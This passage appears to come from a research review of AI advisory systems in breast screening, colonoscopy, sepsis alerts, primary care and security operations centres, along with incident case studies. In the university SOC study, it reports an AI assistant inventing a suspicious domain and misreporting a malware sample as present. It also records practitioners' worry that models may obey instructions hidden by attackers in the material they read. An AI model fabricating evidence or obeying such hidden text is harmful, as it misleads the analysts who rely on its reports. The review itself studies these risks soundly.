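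The panel may be right, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the grade that usually grows most slowly. The next screening round should help settle this. If the software mainly brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in that round among the women previously screened with it. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

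It is also uncertain how well the result would carry over to other countries. The trial used one program, one make of X-ray machine, and 16 mostly experienced radiologists who recall only about 2% of women. A much larger trial has begun in England, with nearly 700,000 women due to take part over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

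### PRAIM, where radiologists chose whether to use the software

The German study PRAIM covered more women and a wider range of clinics than MASAI, but it did not assign anyone at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The study involved 119 radiologists and used X-ray machines from five manufacturers. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

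Two radiologists read every examination, as is usual in Germany. Each could use either their ordinary viewing program or Vara's, and an examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of them submitted the report from Vara's viewer. The software tagged as "normal" the roughly 57% of examinations that looked least suspicious. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided the safety net described earlier, warning radiologists who had judged the examination normal. It gave no opinion on the rest.

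The safety net message appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 541 recalls and the detection of 204 cancers. More than a third of those recalls found a cancer, compared with about 15% of recalls across the study. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204, although the second radiologist, who read independently, may have flagged some anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected messages were correct. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

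After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, which made the AI group's detection rate 17.6% higher. Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before opening a case. Some used Vara's viewer to read all the examinations with this tag and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. This moved suspicious cases into the control group and made the software look worse at finding cancer than it was. The researchers learned of the habit while still collecting data and had to abandon their original analysis plan.

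Radiologists chose when to use Vara's viewer, so the researchers estimated how likely each pair was to use it for a case with a given tag, and gave the most weight to examinations where either choice was about equally likely. Without this correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the control group. The claim that the software caused no extra recalls therefore depends entirely on the correction.

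The correction seems to have worked reasonably well. It recovered the right answer in simulations, and it gave a difference of only 0.8% in a placebo comparison where there should have been no effect. But the margin of error on that comparison was about 11 percentage points either way, so some bias could remain. The correction also treats all cases without a "normal" tag alike. If radiologists were especially likely to take the most suspicious of these to their usual program, the study still understates the cancers found with the software.

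A more serious doubt is whether all the additional cancers needed treatment. In PRAIM, about 60% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which doctors treat although some cases would never become invasive. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. In MASAI, only 30% of the additional cancers were in situ. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, which would show whether the extra detections prevented later ones.

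Together, PRAIM and MASAI make a good case that software can help radiologists find more cancers without many more false alarms. Either study alone would be less convincing, because PRAIM's result might come from its statistical analysis and MASAI's might hold only in southern Sweden.

### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software highlights possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

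Randomised trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy have found large gains in the adenoma detection rate. Sánchez cites one trial of 685 patients in which the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another of 1,058 patients in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) report in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that a pooled analysis of 20 trials found an average gain of 8.1 percentage points.

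Results from routine care are more mixed. An American study compared 42 randomly selected veterans' hospitals and clinics that received the software with 97 that did not. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that, over more than 334,000 colonoscopies, the software significantly increased detection among doctors of every skill level. However, *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covered about 17,600 colonoscopies, found an adenoma detection rate only about 2 percentage points higher with the software (29.5% compared with 27.3%). The rate for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, was no higher (5.6% compared with 5.7%).

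Most of the additional growths are tiny, and the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that it is unclear whether finding them prevents deaths. It also notes that doctors who use the software remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are generally harmless. The problem resembles overdiagnosis in breast screening, although having a small polyp removed is much less of a burden than being treated for breast cancer.

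### Whether doctors lose the skill

Budzyń and colleagues studied whether doctors who regularly work with detection software lose some of their ability to work without it, an effect known as deskilling. Four Polish centres had introduced the software in late 2021 for a separate trial, and from then on it was active on some days and inactive on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the roughly three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

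The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

A before-and-after comparison of this kind can show that unaided detection fell, but not that the software caused the fall, because no similar centres went without the software over the same months. Anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall, including the mix of patients. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

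The reason for the examination is harder to adjust for, because it was missing from the records of 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones. In a Norwegian study described below, doctors found sizeable polyps in 56% of patients who came for follow-up of an earlier polyp or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came because of symptoms. A modest change in why patients came could therefore explain part of the fall in Poland.

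Even if the software caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because three months seems a short time for doctors to lose an ability built up over decades. They may instead have got used to the software's help and searched less carefully on days without it, a habit that would be easier to reverse. It is also unclear whether the fall did any harm. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination was practically unchanged, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, though these are too rare for the study to have detected a moderate drop.

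*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports a more direct test by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026). Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before they had the software, while they had it, and after it was removed. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

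| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the software was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The researchers had hoped the inexperienced doctors would learn from the software and keep some of the gain, but found no clear sign of that.

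This is evidence against a large loss of skill, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, where the software makes the most difference and any loss of attention might show first. The inexperienced doctors had many more months of practice by the third phase, which could have hidden a small loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

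The two studies also tested different situations. The Norwegian doctors knew that the software had been permanently removed, while the Polish doctors had it on some days but not others. People may search more carefully when they know that help won't return. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is closer to the Polish situation because the hospital had the software in only half of its examination rooms. It found no evidence of deskilling over three years, though it too was observational and covered a single centre.

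The Polish result is a warning that other studies have so far not confirmed. For a clinic that always runs the software, an 8-point gain with it would matter more than a 6-point loss without it. The risk is mainly to patients whose doctor has to work without the software, either because it has failed or because the doctor has moved to another hospital.

### Sepsis alerts on the ward

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs rapid treatment with antibiotics. Some hospitals use software that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic record and alerts staff when that risk is high. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, had provided such a model to hundreds of hospitals before Wong and colleagues (2021) published an independent test of it.

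The study covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them involved sepsis. It therefore missed two thirds of the cases, and 88% of the stays it flagged were false alarms. The area under the curve, which Sánchez also cites, was 0.63. This means the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

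The practical benefit was even smaller, because staff were already treating most of the patients the model correctly flagged. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

Sánchez adds that a doctor at the bedside can recognise an alert that plainly contradicts the patient's condition, but routine use did not reveal that the model's scores were unreliable across patients as a whole. Discovering this required a deliberate comparison of thousands of scores with patients' outcomes.

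A better-known success is TREWS, an early-warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals, where doctors could confirm or dismiss each alert. They looked at 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a doctor confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

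This comparison is between quick and slow responses to an alert, so it can't show what would have happened without the system. Doctors may respond faster when the signs of sepsis are obvious or the ward is well staffed, and those patients might do better anyway. The low death rate is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for the system than it seems.

A small randomised trial suggests that even a mediocre model can be useful if the alert reaches the right person. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested Epic's model on 598 patients in an American emergency department. For half of them, the alert appeared in the record and went to a pharmacist. These patients typically received antibiotics 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Emergency departments suit such alerts because patients have just arrived and treatment has usually not begun.

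Epic has since revised its model, so the Michigan figures don't describe the current version. Epic also advises hospitals to adapt the model to their own patients' records. Because accuracy can then differ between hospitals, a good result at one doesn't reliably predict the result at another, and each would need to repeat something like the Michigan test.

### A language model in Nairobi clinics

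The trials of language models described earlier used written cases. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a language model in live care, in a joint project between OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Their tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes and decisions during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. The clinician decides how to respond.

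The study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

This result contrasts with the earlier trial in which GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores on written cases. One likely reason is that the clinicians in Nairobi didn't have to think of a question to ask. The tool checked a plan they had already made and interrupted only when it found a problem, much like the safety net in PRAIM. The project's staff also worked to get clinicians to use the tool, and Korom and colleagues consider this effort necessary for the result.

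These results warrant caution because OpenAI helped run the study of its own model and because the reviewers judged written records. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better than it was. At follow-up, slightly fewer patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, but the difference could have been due to chance. Most primary care patients recover anyway, so a study would need to be very large, or focus on serious illness, to detect an effect on health.

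### Why mammography gains where many reader studies do not

The chest X-ray experiment described earlier found no average gain from software that was better than most of the radiologists, but MASAI and PRAIM found clear gains in detection. Several differences between the studies could explain the contrasting results.

Screening mammography is an unusually stable task. Radiologists look at the same standard views and answer the same question thousands of times a year, and developers can train their programs on definite answers from biopsies. Sepsis is at the other extreme, because its signs overlap with those of many other illnesses, the patient's condition changes by the hour, and treatment often begins before anyone is sure of the diagnosis. Colonoscopy is in between, because the growths are easy to define but the software can only examine the parts of the bowel that the doctor shows it.

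MASAI also differed from most reader studies in what it compared. Those studies compare one doctor using software with one doctor working without it, so the software is useful only if it improves that doctor's decisions. European breast screening usually uses two readers, so MASAI could have succeeded without any gain in accuracy, by showing that one reader with software did as well as two readers for most women. Double reading also helps limit false alarms, because radiologists can take a doubtful case to a consensus meeting. In MASAI, the software gave its highest score to 7.2% of women, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1%.

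MASAI changed who read each mammogram as well as what they saw. The base rate of cancer can then differ considerably between mammograms read by one radiologist and those read by two. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the older version of a program with a similar ten-point scale gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening. If the same was true in MASAI, about 1 in 13 of the women whose images went to two radiologists had a cancer that the radiologists could find, compared with about 1 in 1,100 of the others. Second readers spent almost all their time on the group where a second reading was most likely to matter, and readers knew which group each mammogram was in.

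But this can't be the whole explanation, because PRAIM kept two readers for everyone and still found a gain. Unlike the chest X-ray program, PRAIM's software showed no prediction when its confidence was low, so radiologists never saw the kind of mid-range prediction that had made the chest X-ray readers less accurate. It also displayed its warnings only after the radiologist had reached a verdict.

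Hernström and colleagues report that two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, found gains of only 4% to 5%. In those studies, the software mainly sent additional cases for further human review. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI did better because its radiologists could see the scores and marks as they read, though they also mention that the programs were different.

The software's accuracy may matter less from now on. In the same Norwegian study, a newer version gave its top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (93.5%), but the figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. Several other programs have reached almost the same overall accuracy. The study suggests that programs working alone may be approaching a ceiling, in which case further gains would come mainly from how they are combined with radiologists.

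MASAI can't show which part of its design produced the benefit, because it introduced the scores, the marks, the second reader for high scores and the instruction to recall women with the highest scores together. A trial that gave some radiologists only the scores and others only the marks could begin to separate the effects of those two.

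## Field studies, interviews and incident reports from security

None of the security studies discussed so far randomised live work the way MASAI did with mammograms. Most of what researchers know about advisory systems in working SOCs comes from watching analysts, reading their queries, interviewing them, and studying records of incidents that went wrong. This evidence is better at showing how analysts use advice than whether the advice makes their decisions more accurate.

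### Fourteen months in a university SOC

The most detailed account is of the university SOC whose assistant was discussed earlier. Two doctoral students joined the SOC as Tier 1 analysts, learned its tools and worked regular shifts for about fourteen months. Banstola and colleagues report that analysts spent much of each shift copying values between browser tabs. They looked up which internal machine had contacted an outside address, then who owned that machine, and each search depended on the result of the one before. Deciding whether an alert mattered took only a small part of the time.

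The researchers built the assistant to do these searches and draft the report in the SOC's usual format. It used a fairly small language model running on a computer inside the SOC, so no names or internal addresses left the university. The two researchers first used it on their own tickets, then offered it to other analysts for the last four months. Managers limited access to more experienced analysts, who had all worked there for at least six months, because novices might overlook its mistakes. Nobody had to use it. Between 29 April and 31 July 2026, six analysts used it on 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100.

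Analysts hardly used the tool at first. Only 3 of the 108 tickets date from before 28 May, when the researchers added the screenshots described earlier. In the last four weeks on record, analysts used the tool for about 48% of the SOC's tickets. They had always attached such screenshots to their own reports, and reviewers expected them. The language model could produce only text, so it could not have made up an image. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the later tickets.

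The screenshots probably explain a good part of this change, but the comparison is weak. The baseline is only three tickets, analysts had more time to get used to the assistant, and the researchers also improved the layout of its reports in July. A screenshot also shows only that a lookup took place and what it returned, so the assistant could still have looked up the wrong thing.

On one ticket, the alert was for a Windows computer that had contacted a public service for looking up one's own internet address, which password-stealing malware often does. The alert linked to a known sample of such malware as documentation. The assistant looked up the sample and reported it as though it were on the computer, even though its own search had found no sign of it there. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine, but it would not have shown whether the malware was on the computer.

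### What the analysts kept and what they changed

The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. Analysts reused the text, in whole or in part, on 98 of the 108 tickets (91%). They agreed with the draft's verdict on only 72 (67%) and kept its recommended action on 74 (69%). The reuse rate therefore measures how useful the drafts were as material for a report, and overstates how often analysts accepted the assistant's judgment.

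| Assistant's draft verdict | Filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, making 34 of them less serious. Many of the changes concerned the student tunnels described earlier. Analysts changed seven tickets from malicious to benign, and Banstola and colleagues count only one of these, the malware ticket, as a clear error by the assistant. Most of the others depended on how much an address's clean reputation should count against a match with an attack signature, and in four of them the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

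On another ticket, the assistant invented a suspicious web domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as evidence that analysts stayed vigilant. They had the assistant's full logs and recorded no other invention in the 108 tickets, which is some reassurance that it rarely made up facts.

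The study is less reassuring about wrong conclusions drawn from real facts. Analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts, and nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. All 38 verdicts may well have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But if one of the tickets was an attack, the study would probably not have revealed it, and wrong benign verdicts did the most harm in Bono's phishing trial.

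On 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts sent the assistant no further message after the opening request. They either used most of its draft or wrote their own report. Some preferred to change the assistant's standing instructions, which set the order of its searches and the layout of its report. When analysts had written these instructions themselves, the filed report typically matched the draft by 98%, compared with 70% under the original instructions. But even a report written from scratch matched the draft by about 50%, because it mentioned the same addresses and devices. A draft in the analyst's preferred layout will also match the final report more closely, whether or not the analyst trusts it more.

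### How much time the assistant saved

The estimated time saving of 30% to 50% applies to the three analysts who used the assistant most. The software recorded how long each ticket took with the assistant, but the SOC had no such record for tickets handled by hand, so the researchers relied on the analysts' own estimates for those.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the assistant | Analyst's estimate by hand |
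|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

The records are consistent with a time saving for A2 and A3. They are ambiguous for A5, because the median time is far above the estimate for a routine ticket and the claimed saving of ten minutes comes from an interview with A5. The recorded times include interruptions, which makes the assistant look slower than it was, but analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have chosen those it handled well. The researchers also built the tool they were evaluating and worked alongside the analysts who estimated its benefits.

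Analyst A2 said the saved time went into examining tickets in more depth. Near the end of the study, A2 also said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the assistant). That may be a sensible preference for a good tool, but this SOC also trains students, and the study did not test whether students who let software do the searches still learn to do them.

The result may not carry over to other SOCs. A company's network has different alerts, and few SOCs have researchers on staff who can adapt a tool within weeks. Banstola and colleagues add that analysts may have been careful because the tool had no official approval and they used it at their own risk. They might check less if management approved it.

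### What analysts ask a chatbot

In a study separate from their work on ContextBuddy, Singh and colleagues analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at a single SOC sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts used it as a general chatbot, with no specially built access to the SOC's systems. According to Ndichu and colleagues, 31% of the queries were about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% were about writing or editing text. In the first group, an analyst might paste in an obscure command from a log and ask what it does.

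Analysts averaged about seven queries each per month. Some used the chatbot steadily, so many others must have used it even less, and 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations. These analysts seem to have treated it as a reference book for occasional problems, whereas the university's analysts eventually gave their assistant about half of all tickets. Analysts might use a newer model more.

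Banstola and colleagues summarise the study as showing that analysts used the model to interpret evidence but made the decisions themselves. A log of queries is better evidence for the claim about interpretation than for the claim about decisions. If an analyst asks what a command does, learns from the chatbot that it is harmless, and closes the alert, the analyst has formally made the decision, but the chatbot's answer determined it. To tell how much the analyst contributed, researchers would have to link each query to its ticket and see what else the analyst checked.

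Banstola and colleagues cite research by Kramer and colleagues, who studied incident summaries using 50 real incidents and 18 analysts. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. Analysts who worked with the model could save effort and produce more readable and consistent summaries.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

Interviews can reveal reasons that logs don't record. In 2022, before language models were common in SOCs, Alahmadi and colleagues set out to explain why academic researchers generally regarded false positives as a serious problem when Kokulu and colleagues had found that practitioners did not.

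In a small survey, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 2 disagreed. But the interviews, at seven SOCs, showed that the term covered two different things. Analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, from the benign triggers described earlier. An analyst may therefore think a rule works well because it correctly spots outdated software, while a researcher who agrees on the facts counts the same alerts as false positives.

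Better-written rules can prevent false alarms. Benign triggers come from rules that already work as written, so reducing them would require giving the tool information about the organisation, such as which old systems it has decided to keep. Alahmadi and colleagues list this kind of context among five properties of a useful alarm.

The same survey asked whether tools often missed attacks. Five practitioners agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral. The exact split means little with only 20 respondents, but one would expect many neutral answers from people who seldom learn about attacks their tools have missed. Eighteen of the 20 wanted a person involved in detection and early analysis.

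Analysts also wear out or dismiss alerts too quickly for reasons other than the number of alerts. Alahmadi and colleagues cite earlier fieldwork in which some SOCs judged analysts by how many tickets they closed, which gives analysts a reason to hurry even when the queue is short.

### The fear of missed attacks

By 2026, practitioners' main worry had shifted from false alarms to missed attacks. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The practitioners feared that language models would reassure analysts about alerts that deserved a closer look.

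Participants rated five risks presented by the interviewers, and nearly all rated over-reliance highest, above invented facts and leaks of confidential data. A few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager described how checking might disappear without anyone deciding to stop it. The model works well for a while, then people "skip the review, because it's easier", and eventually the model is making decisions that nobody formally assigned to it. Participants also mentioned fatigue, time pressure, and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine helps make the decision.

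Many of them thought language models were most useful to junior staff, who have the most to look up, but some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. The managers at the university SOC responded by keeping novices away from the assistant, which meant that the people it might have helped most could not use it.

A majority wanted language models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to a person. This follows from the harm a missed attack can do, but it would also bring back the long queues that led SOCs to want help. One manager's model repeatedly reported the nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. If a cautious model raises enough alerts like that, analysts may start dismissing them without looking and miss a real attack.

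Nearly all participants suggested giving the model access to relevant documents and records when it answers, but only one reported doing so. Many also warned that the model might follow instructions an attacker had hidden in material it reads, a danger that was not on the interviewers' list. A SOC's assistant often processes material that attackers may have written, whereas a patient's scan doesn't normally contain text written to deceive the software.

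These interviews are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but weaker evidence of how often it happens. The interviewers introduced over-reliance as a risk, so participants might not have named it unprompted, even though they rated it highly. People may also underreport how often they skip checks. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some complaints about the models' technical ability may already be out of date. The complaints about missing context will probably last longer, because even a better model lacks information about the backups unless someone provides it.

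### Why surveys of alert volume are weak evidence

Many published figures on alert fatigue come from companies that sell a remedy for it. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes a survey by Vectra, which makes detection tools, in which practitioners said false alarms caused burnout and let real threats through. A Vectra vice president interpreted the results. An opinion column in SC Media states that 81% of security teams consider more than a fifth of their cloud alerts false. Bitdefender, another security company, cites a survey in which about 42% of companies said they took months or years on average to resolve an incident.

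The commercial interest is one reason for caution, and the survey method is another. Respondents usually estimate such figures from memory, and nobody checks the estimates against the logs. The answers also depend on whether respondents count benign triggers as false positives. Similar caution applies to the global figures on ignored alerts mentioned earlier.

Counts from a SOC's own records, like those from the supercomputing centre, are much better evidence of alert volume, but they don't show that volume causes missed attacks. To show that, researchers would have to compare how accurately the same analysts handle similar alerts on busy and quiet days.

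The 2013 theft of credit card data from the retailer Target shows how easily alert fatigue becomes the accepted explanation. The SC Media column says that the SOC overlooked the alerts because it had been handling so many false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues give a more careful account, in which analysts in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it, perhaps because the team there was sceptical of such alarms. Fatigue may have contributed, but the analysts in Bangalore took the alarm seriously, and the response failed after they handed it over.

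### A cancelled alert at a Baltimore County school

Official records document some handovers minute by minute. They can show where a decision went wrong, but they cover only cases that went badly, so they can't show how often people handle similar alerts correctly.

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert software to search camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos and was sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's safety department either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff receive the alerts only for awareness.

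The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two district safety officials and a school-safety coordinator from the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the empty bag, The Baltimore Banner reported.

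The reviewers had therefore corrected the software's mistake within two minutes, but the handover of their decision to the principal failed. The state's Inspector General for Education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Doing this on a phone could easily hide the separate text message announcing the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal also tried to reach the safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

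The principal had no authority to validate the alert but could still make a phone call. Anyone who believes that a student has a gun has a strong reason to call the police at once, so a message sent "for awareness" in effect gave the principal a way around the reviewers. The reviewers had rejected an ambiguous image, but after the call the precinct received a report of a person with a weapon. Ten of the fifteen people who received the original alert worked for the police department, and one police employee had helped to cancel it, but the published timeline doesn't mention anyone telling the officers on their way to the school that it had been canceled.

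The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, viewing alerts in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. The district had promised more training, and the Inspector General could not confirm who had attended the original sessions because there were no records. But message design seems at least as important. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, so the alert should change visibly on every recipient's screen when a reviewer cancels it. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the Inspector General's finding that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

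Allen's family suspected that the software had flagged Allen for being Black. The Inspector General found no bias, and noted that the software detects objects and doesn't use race as an input. But software can still make more mistakes about one racial group than another, so comparing false-alarm rates across groups of students would be a better test.

### Real alerts taken for false ones at 3CX

People at 3CX dismissed real alerts, whereas people at Kenwood acted on a false one. 3CX makes software for phone calls over the internet and had more than 600,000 customers. In March 2023, attackers got malicious code into an update of its desktop app. The app looked like a genuine 3CX product because it carried a valid digital signature, as NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* confirms.

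SentinelOne, a security product that some of these customers used, began detecting suspicious behaviour by the app on 22 March and blocked it automatically. Goodin (2023) reports in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* that customers asked about this on 3CX's forum the same day. The forum's moderators treated the detections as SentinelOne's mistake and told customers to contact SentinelOne, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. A week later another security firm, CrowdStrike, published evidence of an attack and linked it to North Korea. 3CX confirmed the problem the next day and eventually told customers to uninstall the app.

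Customers could decide whether to keep the app on their own computers, but only 3CX could withdraw the update for everyone. Its chief executive, Nick Galea, explained the delay in an interview for CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*. He said security products often flagged apps of this kind, so "we didn't take it that seriously". The company uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs, and none of them flagged it. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes Galea as saying that the company checked again a few days later and got the same result.

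The past false alarms were a good reason for some doubt, since apparently very few alerts had turned out to be real attacks. The mistake was to give the clean VirusTotal results too much weight. Antivirus programs often recognise malicious files because they resemble known ones, and this code was new. SentinelOne had reacted to what the app did when it ran. A clean scan was therefore weak evidence that SentinelOne was wrong, and repeating the scan added almost nothing, because the same programs were likely to miss the file again.

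The handover from customers to the people who could investigate the app also failed. Each customer saw one blocked program, which could easily have been a false alarm. 3CX could see that several customers had reported the same behaviour soon after an update, a pattern that should have counted for more than any single alert. The moderators sent customers back to SentinelOne, whose staff could not inspect how 3CX had built the app.

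### An alert that waited 58 hours at Capita

In the same month, a real alert at the British outsourcing company Capita went unanswered for more than two days. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, later fined the company £14 million. The regulator's penalty notice (ICO, 2025) reconstructs the attack from reports by Microsoft and by Capita.

An employee's computer downloaded a malicious file at 7:52 a.m. on 22 March 2023. A high-priority alert followed at 8:00, and at about 8:50 the SOC received another alert that it had missed its response deadline. At 12:21 the attacker logged in to another machine with an administrator's account. The SOC did not isolate the original computer until 6:07 p.m. on 24 March, 58 hours after the download, according to the ICO.

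Software at Capita identified the attack almost immediately and took some automatic action, but it left isolating the computer to the security operations centre (SOC). Trethowans' *Lessons from the ICO's Capita enforcement action* reports that Capita's own rules required staff to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, and that the SOC had fallen well short of this for at least six months. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, often only one analyst was on shift. The handover from the alert queue to a person failed, and the reminder could not fix this because it went to the same overstretched SOC.

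Ropes & Gray also reports the regulator's view that isolating the computer within four hours would probably have prevented the later damage. The attacker used the administrator's account 4 hours and 21 minutes after the alert, so an analyst starting an afternoon shift would already have been too late to stop the attack at the first computer.

When the SOC acted, it isolated that one computer, scanned it for viruses and changed its user's password, but the attacker already had the administrator's account and kept exploring the network. Almost five days passed before the attacker began copying data, which eventually included more than 6.6 million personal records. If the original alert had led to a Tier 2 investigation of how far the attacker had got, most of that loss might have been prevented, even after the 58-hour delay.

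## Whether the machine should decide the clear cases alone

The alert at Capita waited 58 hours for an analyst. Under selective automation, the machine decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people, so clear cases don't wait in a queue.

Letting the machine decide clear cases alone can be more accurate as well as faster. People are often wrong when they overrule software. They also miss more targets when targets are rare, as they are among the cases that software rates harmless. In Microsoft's email trial, the agent alone judged more emails correctly than the analysts who saw its advice. Checking clear cases also takes time that people need for doubtful ones. In a SOC that already ignores most of its alerts, clear cases may get no decision at all unless software closes them.

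### Measuring where people add accuracy

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, turn this argument into a method. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the chest X-ray experiment. The method needs a calibrated probability x from the machine that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". It also needs V(x), the share of cases that people get right when they see that probability. A machine deciding alone picks the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer should therefore automate a case when

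V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

Someone who used the advice perfectly would never be less accurate than the machine, because they could always copy it. So automation improves accuracy only where people use the advice badly.

A designer who has measured V can predict the accuracy of arrangements that nobody has tried. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which cases the machine has already decided.

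The researchers tested the method on fact-checking. American adults recruited online judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and they could look things up. GPT-4o, without internet access, supplied the probabilities. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. The table shows three points on the resulting curve.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Estimated accuracy of people who see the probability |
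|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did worse than the AI whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and usually did better in between. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried several arrangements.

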